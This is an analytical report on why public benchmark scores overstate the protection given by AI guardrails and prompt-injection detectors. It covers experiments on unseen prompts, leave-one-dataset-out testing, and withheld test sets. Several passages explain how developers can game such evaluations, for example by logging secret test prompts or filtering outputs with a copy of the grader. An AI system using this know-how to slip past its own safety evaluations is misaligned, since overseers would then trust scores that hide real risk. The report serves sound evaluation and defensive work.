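A couple of percentage points matter most near a pass threshold. If a laboratory requires 92%, a version with a true rate of 90% has just under a 2% chance of passing by luck. With 100 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is more than 80%.

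These figures are close to a worst case, because successive versions of a product usually make many of the same mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that image classifiers agree far more than their accuracy alone would imply, and proved that such similarity limits overfitting. If the scores of every pair of versions have correlation *r*, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). At a correlation of 0.9, the best score among 100 versions would be only about 0.75 points too high.

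The versions will also differ in quality, so picking the one with the highest score helps users somewhat. Suppose the true rates of the 100 versions are spread around 90% with a standard deviation of 0.95 points, the same as the standard error of the test. The winner should score about 3.4 points above the average version. Half of that lead is luck, so the winner is about 1.7 points better than average, and its advertised score overstates its true rate by the same amount.

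Selection happens in practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two AI models gave the better answer. The site isn't a fixed test set, but choosing the best of several noisy scores works the same way there. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before it released Llama 4. To see the effect of luck alone, they entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between the two entries. The margins of error were about 20 points, so a difference of this size is expected from chance, and a provider allowed to keep the better entry would gain from it. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site, but their experiment is simple enough for others to repeat.

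Guardrail developers often work with much smaller sets. In *GuardNet*, Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of a guardrail on 50 cases that a language model had written. At a true rate of 90%, the standard error on 50 cases is 4.2 percentage points, so a developer could easily mistake a version that scored well by chance for a better one. Neves and colleagues acknowledged that the set was too small for claims of statistical significance and added a separate test on 200 public cases.

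This kind of selection can happen without planning. A team that keeps each week's change only if it raises the score will have chosen among dozens of versions after a year. Oblakov and colleagues report that three of their test sets influenced such decisions. They reserved a fourth set of 156 requests and used it once, after finishing the product. In their comparison of 35 guardrails, theirs came third overall but fifth without the three groups of tests they had written and used in development. Selection may have caused part of that difference, but those tests were also mostly in Russian, the language the product was built for.

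### Shaping the product around the test's categories

A vendor that knows which types of attack a test covers can tune its product to the test without seeing the prompts. It can assign engineers to those types in proportion to their weight in the score.

For example, suppose a test gives equal weight to ten types of attack, but half of all real attacks are of one type, instructions hidden in documents, and the other nine types make up the rest in equal shares. With the same effort, the vendor could raise its detection rate by 20 percentage points either for hidden instructions or for each of three other types.

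| Where the vendor puts the effort | Rise in the test score | Rise in protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 2 points | 10 points |
| Three other types | 6 points | 3.3 points |

The option that raises the score most gives users a third of the protection they could have had. A tester wouldn't find this problem by using a new set with the same ten equal categories, because the product would do just as well on it. The tester would have to compare the score with the product's results on the mix of attacks that customers face, including types that the test leaves out.

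A filter can also learn features that are typical of a dataset but unrelated to attacks in general. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work on prompt-injection detectors in which a large share of the features they used were shortcuts of this kind. It's not clear how narrow this makes commercial guardrails. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports tests of 19 guardrails in eight domains, such as social media. Most did better in some domains than in others, but a guardrail that did well on one kind of social media content usually did well on the other kinds too. The researchers concluded that guardrails aren't merely overfitted to narrow categories. This is reasonable evidence against the narrowest tuning, but a vendor could still have concentrated on whole domains that are popular in public tests.

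Again, the vendor may mean well. A team that reads a test report and works on the category where its product scored lowest would say it is responding to feedback. Of the practices described so far, only recognising the test in order to cheat requires an intent to mislead.

### Why a high public score is weak evidence

The reasons for distrusting a high score on a public test set form a short argument:

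1. The vendor can see the test cases, or its own scores on them.
2. A higher score is worth money to the vendor.
3. Some changes raise the score by more than they raise protection.
4. The tester can't tell these changes from real improvements.
5. Therefore, a high score on a public test set is weak evidence of protection.

**The vendor can see the cases or its scores.** This is true of any public test set. The best objection is that access doesn't prove use, since a vendor can exclude the public cases from training, and some search for overlaps. But the web-data example shows that a vendor may use the cases without knowing it, and a buyer usually has only the vendor's word that it excluded them. The objection is stronger for laboratories that keep their prompts secret, although repeated scoring can still leak information about them.

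Vendors advertise their scores, so a higher score seems likely to increase sales, but tuning to the test can also damage a vendor's reputation. A customer that suffers a breach may leave and tell others. Testers can also punish vendors. According to CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating* (2015), Tencent and Qihoo were both among AV-TEST's top six vendors in March 2015. They lost their rankings within about two months.

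Concern for its reputation should restrain a vendor from understating its false-positive rate more than from overstating its detection rate. Staff notice false alarms every day, but an attack that the guardrail misses raises no alarm, and the customer may never find out about it. Reputation is also a poor guide at the time of purchase.

*The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, a blog post by HackAPrompt organiser Schulhoff, describes a company's security chief who sees an automated tool break the company's AI models and then buys a guardrail that supposedly catches almost every attack. Schulhoff calls this account somewhat speculative, and he sells training and attack testing himself, but he also says that people in the industry complained to him about misleading evaluations. Vendors can also tune a product by accident, so the conclusion doesn't depend on them being greedy.

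**Some changes raise the score more than they raise protection.** The best objection comes from older research on image recognition, where many experts expected this effect but found little of it. By 2019, researchers had competed for almost a decade on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two public collections of labelled images. Recht and colleagues collected new test images, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran old and recent models on them.

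On the new test sets, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The newer models' lead grew on the new images, whereas much of it should have disappeared if it had come from tuning. On the old CIFAR-10 set, the best model beat one of the weakest by 12.8 points (98.4% against 85.6%), and on the new set it won by 22.4 points (95.5% against 73.1%). Across all models, each extra point on the old set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set.

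Recht and colleagues blamed the lower scores mainly on slightly harder images. They built three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how often human labellers had agreed that an image matched its label. Average accuracy ranged from 2.1 points above the original to 11.8 points below it. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later found a statistical bias in how the new images had been matched to the old ones. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

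Other data support this. For *Cold Case* (2019), researchers reconstructed 50,000 lost test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in use for a quarter of a century. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), replications on all three collections found that models did worse on new images, but those that did better on the old set also did better on the new one.

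*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle, which shows entrants their scores on one part of a test set and picks the winner by scores on another. Some competitions had up to 35,000 entries, yet overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes the public scores as easy to overfit, but its main examples are the competitions with the largest gaps between public and final scores, so they can't show how common such gaps are.

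These studies are good evidence that choosing among many models does little harm on a large test set, but much weaker evidence about guardrails. Kaggle entrants never saw the correct answers to the test cases, and image researchers normally trained on separate images, whereas a guardrail vendor can train on the public attacks themselves. Roelofs and colleagues found their largest gaps in competitions with tiny or badly divided test sets, and suggested using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against overfitting. Many guardrail tests have a few hundred. Unlike photographs, attackers also change their methods in response to a defence.

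A certificate depends on the level of the score, so a product can lose its pass even if the ranking stays the same. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% on the original images to 72.2% on the new ones, so it would have failed an 80% threshold. Recht and colleagues noted that their results don't rule out that every model overfitted by roughly the same amount. Guardrails can lose far more than these image models did. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the guardrail that scored highest on public prompts fell from 91.0% to 33.8% on new ones.

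**The tester can't tell tuning from improvement.** This premise holds for a tester that has only the public set. The laboratories caught Tencent and Qihoo, but both cases involved something a tester could find by inspecting the product or disguising the test. A tuned filter leaves no such trace. An audit of its training data could reveal overlaps with the test set, but Liu found only two of fifteen detectors whose developers had published enough for one, and a search for exact copies misses paraphrases. A tester with new test cases can measure the difference directly, so this is the premise that a better test can most easily make false.

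A high score is weaker evidence of quality when more poor products can reach it. Suppose half of all guardrails are good, and 80% of the good ones score at least 95% on a public test set. If only 10% of the poor ones reach that score, a guardrail that reaches it has an 89% chance of being good. If tuning lets 60% of the poor ones reach it, the chance falls to 57%, only slightly above the 50% chance before the test.

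## Experiments comparing public test sets with unseen prompts

A gap between performance on public test sets and on unseen prompts is easy to find but hard to explain, because the unseen prompts may simply be more difficult. A November 2025 study that found a gap of 57 percentage points illustrates this problem.

### Nine guardrails on public and new prompts

Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested ten freely available guardrails on 1,445 prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Nine came from Alibaba, Allen AI, Google, IBM, Meta and NVIDIA, and the tenth was a community version of Meta's LlamaGuard.

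Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from JailbreakBench, two other public collections of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules), and ordinary conversations from the public OpenAssistant project. Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Each prompt was labeled "refuse" or "allow", and a guardrail's accuracy is the share of prompts on which its verdict matched the label. Young's counts by source don't add up to 1,445, but his counts by category do. The category counts imply 800 harmful and 500 harmless public prompts, and 135 harmful and ten harmless new ones.

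The published comparison leaves out the community version. The last column below is this report's estimate, based on the study's other figures, of how far the detection rate alone fell.

| Guardrail | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Fall in points | Estimated fall in detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
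| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |

The two measures differ because harmless prompts made up 38% of the public set but only 7% of the new one. A guardrail that allows almost everything does badly on a set made up almost entirely of attacks, whether or not it has seen them before. LlamaGuard-3-8B, for example, correctly classified 97.3% of all harmless prompts but only 21.8% of all harmful ones. If it had kept those rates on both sets, its accuracy would still have fallen from 50.8% to 27.0%, which is nearly all of its reported fall. The estimates are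 ranges because they depend on how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guardrail got right.

Detection rates fell substantially on new prompts for five of the nine guardrails, although Young concludes that all nine got substantially worse. The other four lost at most 12 points, and two of them may have lost nothing. These four also had the lowest public scores, so their rates could not fall as far, since a tool that catches 22% of public attacks can't drop by 57 points.

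Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which had the smallest gap between its scores on public and unseen prompts, may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard-8B where a company expects new attacks. This seems wrong, because a small gap is only useful if the score on new prompts is good. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was weak on both sets, giving the right answer on only half of all harmful prompts and two-thirds of the harmless ones.

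### Chance can't explain the largest fall

Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 49 of the 145 new prompts (33.8%). The standard error is √(0.338 × 0.662 ÷ 145), or about 3.9 points, giving a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 42%. The true interval is wider because many of the new prompts resemble each other. But even if they were equivalent to only 50 independent prompts, the upper end would be 47%, far below the public score of 91.0%. The difference in the share of harmless prompts between the two sets doesn't explain the drop, since the estimated detection rate also fell by more than 50 points.

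Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, and its performance may not have declined. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about two.

### Why the fall does not prove tuning

Young's new prompts differed in kind from the public ones. A typical public prompt openly asks for a script that hijacks people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In one of Young's, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database, which could be an attack or an ordinary question from a new employee. The first prompt would probably be easier to classify for a guardrail that had seen neither.

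Some of the labels are also open to dispute. One "attack" comes from a customer who wants a late refund because her grandmother has died, but no vendor of a content classifier promises to enforce a shop's returns policy. The reported error rates suggest that a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed was also labelled as a prompt to refuse. The labellers of the new prompts agreed closely, but that doesn't show that the guardrails were meant to block such requests. A tester following AMTSO's draft guidelines would have compared each prompt with the product's claims before counting a miss.

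Young's results on the public prompts also show how much the type of prompt matters. Together, the ten guardrails were wrong on 8.9% to 27.8% of the JailbreakBench prompts, depending on the category, but on 56.9% and 54.8% of the prompts in the two jailbreak collections. Those collections are also public, and one dates from 2022 and 2023. If access to the prompts were enough to produce a high score, the guardrails should have done well on all three sets.

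A safety tool's scores can also vary by subject within a new test. The test cases in *Poly-Guard* were all new, yet WildGuard scored 86.5 out of 100 on finance and 55.0 on code generation, on a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms. A tester that compared an old public set about finance with a new one about code could therefore have reported a large gap even if the tool had not been tuned to the public set.

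The best hint of tuning in Young's data is a change in the ranking. Qwen3Guard-8B beat Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B by six points on public prompts but lost by 13 on new ones. The two tools had similar accuracy on harmless prompts, so a stricter setting probably doesn't explain the change. Harder prompts would normally lower both tools' scores by similar amounts, as harder photographs did in the image experiments of Recht and colleagues, where the ranking hardly changed. But Granite Guardian may have done better on the new prompts because IBM, which makes it, uses a broader definition of harm that covers more of them. Young acknowledges that he can't prove contamination and that he may have favoured styles of attack he expected to succeed.

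### An experiment that would separate the two

A better experiment needs new prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty, and a control guardrail known not to have been trained on the public set.

To match the prompts, the tester could record the topic, length, framing and attack technique of each public prompt and have someone write a new one that fits the same description. People who haven't been told which prompts are new then try to sort them into old and new. If they do no better than chance, the match is reasonably good. The tester also has to run both sets of prompts without a guardrail, to check that the two sets draw harmful responses equally often.

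The control catches any difference in difficulty that remains. It could be an older guardrail whose developer finished it before the public set came out. The tester could also train one after removing the public prompts and their paraphrases from the training data, but the language model underneath must not have read them either. The control should have about the same public score as the product under test, since a tool near 100% or near zero has less room to move. Suppose the results are as follows:

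| | Public prompts | Matched new prompts | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail under test | 91% | 70% | 21 points |
| Control | 88% | 81% | 7 points |

The control lost seven points without any chance to tune, so the new prompts are probably a little harder. The other 14 points are an estimate of the tuning effect:

estimated tuning effect = fall of the tested guardrail − fall of the control

The estimate combines four measured rates, so a precise estimate requires many prompts. If the four results are independent, the 95% margin is about 12 points with 145 prompts in each group and about five points with 1,000. The margin should be smaller in practice because both guardrails are tested on the same prompts and will miss many of the same ones.

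This design still assumes that the new prompts are equally hard for both tools. If the control specialises in the techniques that the new prompts use, its score will fall too little and the estimate of tuning will be too large. Using several controls would reduce this risk.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Researchers who train their own detector can run a related experiment without writing any prompts, because they choose its training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents.

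His detectors are simple classifiers that read a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Developers usually test such detectors by cross-validation. They shuffle all the texts, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Apart from duplicates, the detector never trains on the texts it is tested on, but it trains on thousands of others from the same datasets.

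In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the whole dataset is new to the detector:

1. Set aside one dataset, such as a collection of office emails.
2. Train the detector on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn, and combine the results.

Fomin merged two datasets with the same hidden instructions, which left 17 rounds. He compared the two methods by AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate at every cut-off. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless text. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

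With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, the AUC was 0.996 in the usual cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out, so cross-validation inflated it by 8.4 points. In pairs of one attack and one harmless text, the detector ranked the harmless text higher 8.8% of the time with whole datasets left out, compared with 0.4% in cross-validation. Fomin later repeated the experiment with three other models and found inflation of 8.0, 15.4 and 16.5 points.

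Six of the datasets came with an official set of test texts. For each of these, Fomin trained the detector on other texts from the same dataset and measured its accuracy on the official test texts. He compared this with the detector's accuracy when he left the dataset out of training.

| Dataset | Accuracy when trained on the same dataset | Accuracy when the dataset was left out | Fall in points |
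|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (attacks and harmless texts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (attacks and harmless texts) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (harmless office emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (attacks and harmless texts) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (attacks and harmless texts) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

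The Enron result should worry a company that wants to scan its mail, because the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. All the Enron emails are harmless, so every error is a false alarm. The small falls in accuracy on Deepset and SafeGuard offer limited reassurance, because Deepset's official test has only 116 texts and SafeGuard may resemble other datasets in the collection. The two accuracy columns come from different samples of each dataset, so differences of a point or two mean little.

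Part of each drop comes from the cut-off. Fomin used a cut-off of 0.5 for every dataset in the table, but the best cut-off ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. A detector can therefore rank attacks well above harmless texts in an unfamiliar dataset and still make many errors there, and a customer would have the same problem.

### Shortcuts that belong to one dataset

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in a dataset but is unrelated to the attack. Every text in the Mosscap dataset is an attack, and every text includes the same instruction telling an assistant to keep a password secret. A detector can therefore classify them all correctly by learning to associate this instruction with attacks, without using what the user typed. If a company gave its assistant a similar instruction, the detector might flag every harmless customer question, such as one about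 opening hours.

Emails can also create a shortcut. Another of Fomin's datasets contains about 10,000 malicious emails, all formatted as a subject followed by a body. The Enron emails give the detector many examples of harmless mail. When they are left out of the training data, most of the remaining emails are attacks, and the detector may learn to flag emails in general. This would explain the false alarms on Enron.

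To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many separate features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The detector gives each feature a weight, and Fomin checked how much of the weight survived when he left out a dataset:

retention = smallest value of (weight without one dataset ÷ weight with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 10 with all datasets, 9 without Enron and 0.3 without Jayavibhav. Its retention is 0.03, so almost all its importance comes from Jayavibhav. One of the features Fomin found had about this retention for the same dataset. He called a feature a shortcut if its retention was at most 0.5, and 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts. The share would be 14% with a limit of 0.3 and 56% with a limit of 0.7. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, it was 44% with the 0.5 limit.

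Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts caused the inflated scores. When he removed the 14 features, the AUC on datasets left out of training hardly changed, because other features compensated. A separate classifier identified which of the 18 datasets a text came from with 96.6% accuracy, against 5.6% for guessing, so traces of the source are spread throughout the representation. Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making a detector less dependent on its sources. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a 1.75-point drop to a 0.7-point gain.

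The experiment is relevant to tuning because nobody in it tried to raise a score, and the detector didn't need to memorise any test cases. A vendor that trains on one part of a public dataset and reports its score on another part gets much the same benefit, and can truthfully say that it never trained on the test cases.

The 8.4 points still can't be read as a tuning effect. A dataset left out of training may contain a type of attack that the other datasets lack, which makes the test harder as well as new. It is hard to predict which datasets will be difficult. The detector caught 42.8% of the plain harmful requests in a dataset called HarmBench, but 90.8% of those in another, AdvBench. Overlap between datasets can make the test easier. Fomin found that 10.5% of the texts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset. Leaving one dataset out of training doesn't remove the copies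 in the other, so the false-positive rates on those texts may be too low.

An independent laboratory usually can't use this method on a commercial product, because it would have to retrain the product without each dataset in turn. It could ask the vendor to do the retraining, but then it would have to trust the vendor to report the results honestly.

### A fall to zero with a simpler explanation

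Neves and colleagues reported what looks like the most extreme case of memorisation. The detector ProtectAI v2 had a perfect F1 score on a benchmark that overlaps with public data but scored zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, so a zero means the detector caught no attacks. The researchers concluded that it had memorised public attacks and couldn't recognise new ones.

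Fomin's tests suggest that ProtectAI v2's fall to zero is better evidence of a test that didn't fit the product than of memorisation. The detector caught none of the plain harmful requests in his collection, but 73.6% of the jailbreaks and all of the attempts to extract passwords. JailbreakBench's list of harmful behaviours also consists of plain requests, such as one for instructions on breaking into a company's network, which contain no injected instruction for a prompt-injection detector to find. ProtectAI v2 does have a real weakness, since it caught only 8% of the indirect injections in Fomin's tests.

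### A vendor tests its own product

In *Gate AI* (27 May 2026), Ryle Goehausen and Marcus Sousa of Constellation Network tested their company's product on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. They wanted to avoid two common faults in vendors' tests: choosing a separate cut-off for each benchmark and not disclosing the cut-off.

Goehausen and Sousa chose one cut-off for all 16 benchmarks, the one with the highest F1 at a false-positive rate of no more than 1%. At that setting, the product caught 95.4% of the attacks. Its F1 was only 74.6% on ILION-Bench, a role-playing benchmark. A looser cut-off would have raised that to 83.6%, with a false-positive rate of 7.9% on that benchmark. A vendor free to choose a cut-off for each benchmark could have advertised the higher figure.

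Goehausen and Sousa also checked for near-duplicates. Their software grouped texts whose five-character sequences overlapped by about 80% and kept each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. They used this split only as a check, and the headline scores come from the ordinary split, where near-duplicates can appear in both sets. They acknowledge that the grouping also misses heavy paraphrases and translations.

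These are useful controls, and few vendors publish as much about their method. But the headline scores come from cross-validation, so the product's classifiers trained on samples from every benchmark they were scored on. Fomin's results suggest that such scores overstate performance on attacks from a new source. Goehausen and Sousa did run a leave-one-dataset-out check, and the score on ILION-Bench was again well below the average.

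*Gate AI* ranks the product first on eight benchmarks, but takes the competitors' scores from other publications. The product was trained on about four-fifths of each benchmark, while some competitors may not have been trained on any of it. Others probably were trained on parts of these public sets, so it's hard to say how much of the lead would remain in a fair comparison.

This design cannot remove test cases that were in the underlying language models' original training data. Goehausen and Sousa call this the biggest risk they did not model and propose a later test on attacks written after those models' training ended. Until someone runs that test, the 95.4% describes performance only on familiar public sources.

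### Detectors that keep their scores on new data

Some detectors remain accurate on text from unfamiliar sources. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes DeFuse, a detector for prompt injections that activate only when triggered. Its developers trained it with harmless text from only the Enron emails and tested it on text from other sources. With each document cut to 100 words, the AUC stayed between 0.9996 and 1.0000. DeFuse also caught every attack at the threshold its developers had chosen on the emails, although the false-positive rate ranged from 3.6% to 8.5%, against a target of 5%. It needs a new threshold for documents of other lengths.

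*AlignSentinel* (2026) reports a similar success. Its developers divided eight areas of use into two groups, one including coding and shopping and the other including messaging and social media. A detector trained on one group made almost no errors on the other.

These results show that performance doesn't always fall sharply on new data, but both tests changed only part of what an attacker can change. The DeFuse test used new documents but the same type of attack. The eight areas in the AlignSentinel test all came from its developers' own benchmark, so they may share a style, a problem that leave-one-dataset-out testing is meant to expose. *AlignSentinel* also reports good results on a separate benchmark, IHEval, which is stronger evidence.

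A better test set would show which kind of change a detector can handle. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) takes this approach, using one pool of public data for training and three fixed test sets from other sources. One test set combines attacks with harmless texts designed to look like attacks, while another combines attacks with ordinary harmless texts. A detector that does badly only on the first probably raises too many false alarms, and may still recognise new attacks well.

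Sometimes an unfamiliar format alone makes a guardrail fail. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,000 publicly available safety cases as single prompts, replies, conversations, and logs of one or several agents at work. They retrained a small version of Qwen3Guard on these and tested it on three benchmarks with unfamiliar log formats or safety policies, where its F1 rose by 45 points on average. The original guardrail had therefore failed largely because it couldn't recognise the same kinds of harm in another form, which is a different fault from memorising test cases. On the standard public benchmarks of prompts and replies, F1 changed by less than half a point, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would have thought the two versions equally good.

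## Test sets withheld from vendors

If a laboratory writes its own test prompts and keeps them secret, vendors can't train their guardrails on those prompts, either deliberately or accidentally through text collected from the web.

Withholding a test set does not fully prevent vendors from tuning to it. A vendor that gets a score for each of many versions can release the one that scored highest, even if chance explains the result. It can also concentrate on the test's categories, which the laboratory has to publish so that buyers know what the test covers. The prompts themselves may not stay secret once testing starts, because the laboratory has to send them to the product.

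### Prompts in the vendor's logs

Many guardrails run on the vendor's servers. To test one, the laboratory sends every secret prompt to those servers, and a vendor that logs its traffic has the whole set after a single run. The logs don't include the correct labels, but the vendor's staff can usually recognise an attack. A vendor that routinely retrains its filter on customer traffic would train on the laboratory's prompts even if nobody decided to exploit the logs.

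Suppose a hosted guardrail catches 80% of 1,000 secret attacks, and the vendor then trains it on the logs from the test. If the laboratory reuses the attacks in the next round, the guardrail might catch 99% of them but only 82% of new ones. The original 80% was sound, but the 99% would overstate how well the guardrail handles new attacks. Reusing the attacks also favours hosted products, because a vendor whose software runs on the laboratory's computers doesn't receive the logs.

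The laboratory can ask the vendor not to keep the prompts, but it can't easily check. It can make the attacks harder to find by using ordinary customer accounts and mixing 1,000 attacks with 99,000 harmless requests. Suppose the guardrail catches 900 attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests. The vendor would learn most from the 100 attacks the guardrail missed, but these are scattered among about 98,000 harmless requests that it also allowed. The vendor's staff would have to read almost 1,000 requests to find each one. They could shorten the search with a second detector, so hiding the attacks this way only delays their exposure, and the safest assumption is that a hosted vendor has every prompt the laboratory has sent it.

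### AILuminate's practice and official sets

AILuminate grades AI systems such as chatbots, not guardrails, but it faces the same problem. MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, owns it. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has two sets of 12,000 English prompts. Each set has 1,000 prompts for each of twelve hazard categories, such as violent crimes, privacy and self-harm. Developers can request the practice set, and anyone can download a tenth of it. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and has reserve prompts that it can rotate in to check for overfitting.

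MLCommons drew the practice and official prompts at random from the same pool, so the two sets should be equally hard apart from chance. Young's public and new prompts were not drawn this way, which made the falls in accuracy hard to interpret. Suppose a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to 1% of the practice prompts and 2% of the official ones. If the prompts are independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 0.3 percentage points. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, so the developer has probably tuned the chatbot to the practice prompts.

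The comparison can't detect tuning to features that both sets share. Three suppliers wrote nearly all the prompts, and they could write some as variants of a seed. Unless MLCommons kept variants of the same seed together, some official prompts closely resemble practice prompts. Fomin's detectors did much better on new texts from familiar datasets than on texts from unfamiliar ones. Similarly, a developer that practises on AILuminate could improve its official grade more than its answers to real users.

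A system's score is the percentage of its responses that violate MLCommons' guidelines. Most grades depend on the ratio of that score to the score of a reference system:

ratio = system's violation rate ÷ reference violation rate

MLCommons sets the reference at the worse score of the two best-scoring systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. The last column shows the grades for a reference rate of 2%, or 240 violations in 12,000 responses.

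| Grade | Rule | Violations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of at most 0.1% | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | Ratio of at most 0.5 | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 720 or more |

A group of language models judges the responses. MLCommons designed this evaluator to miss few violations, so it wrongly flags many acceptable responses. These errors partly cancel in the ratio because they also affect the reference, but they don't cancel for the top grade, Excellent. A system that never breaks the guidelines can't get that grade if the evaluator wrongly flags 13 of its 12,000 responses.

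MLCommons keeps both the official prompts and the evaluator's exact design secret. A developer with a copy of the evaluator could install it as a filter in its own product and block every response it would mark as a violation. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the product could then get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. Any laboratory that uses an AI model to judge results has to protect that model for the same reason.

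MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test that combines practice prompts with the private evaluator. Developers can use the results internally but can't publish them under the MLCommons name. To get an official score, they have to arrange a test with MLCommons.

The licence for the practice prompts prohibits training on them, but MLCommons offers an offline practice test for "iterative in-house alignment" of systems to the benchmark. A developer could obey the licence and still adjust its system until the practice score rises. MLCommons discourages techniques that raise the score without a matching gain in safety, such as making a system refuse any question about the tested topics. It can permanently ban a system from the benchmark for breaking its rules. To enforce this, it relies on technical measures and periodic declarations by developers, and neither seems likely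 to expose a subtle case.

The greater weakness is the rule that a system can take the official test only if it is available through a hosting service or an API, an interface for sending requests over the internet. If the developer runs that service, it receives the official prompts. Ghosh and colleagues included this problem in a list of ways a benchmark can fail, and the list grew into the general catalogue described in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). One remedy on the list is never to send prompts to the developer, which is impossible if only the developer can run the system. Another is to confirm with the developer's engineers that they won't record the prompts.

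Repeated testing increases the exposure. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models had been benchmarked by May 2026, so some developers have probably received official prompts more than once. MLCommons' main protection is to add new prompts periodically and check whether systems do worse on them than on the old ones.

People can leak prompts too. MLCommons' contracts prohibit suppliers from selling the same prompts to anyone else. But the working group behind the benchmark includes people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so MLCommons has to withhold the official set from some of its collaborators.

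AILuminate version 1.1 added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). In June 2026 MLCommons offered more than 24,000 prompts per language and published results for English and French, with Chinese and Hindi in development. It also had a draft jailbreak benchmark that focused on open-weight models and didn't name them. A tester can run an open-weight model on its own computers, which would keep the prompts away from the developer.

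### NIST's age-estimation test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoids the problem of hosted products by running vendors' software itself. Its continuing test covers software that estimates a person's age from a photo or video. *FATE AgeEstimation API v2* specifies the software library that each vendor must write and limits its processing time. The vendor runs a validation package, which lets NIST check that the software gives the same output at NIST as it did at the vendor, and sends NIST an encrypted copy of the software. NIST then runs the software on images it does not share.

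Participation is free and the test has no closing date, but NIST accepts software from each vendor at most once every four calendar months. NIST opened the test in September 2023, so a vendor could have made at most ten submissions by October 2026. Vendors do submit more than once. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports results for yoti-004, from the British company Yoti. The other new program in that round was privately-000, so numbering apparently starts at 000 and yoti-004 was probably Yoti's fifth version.

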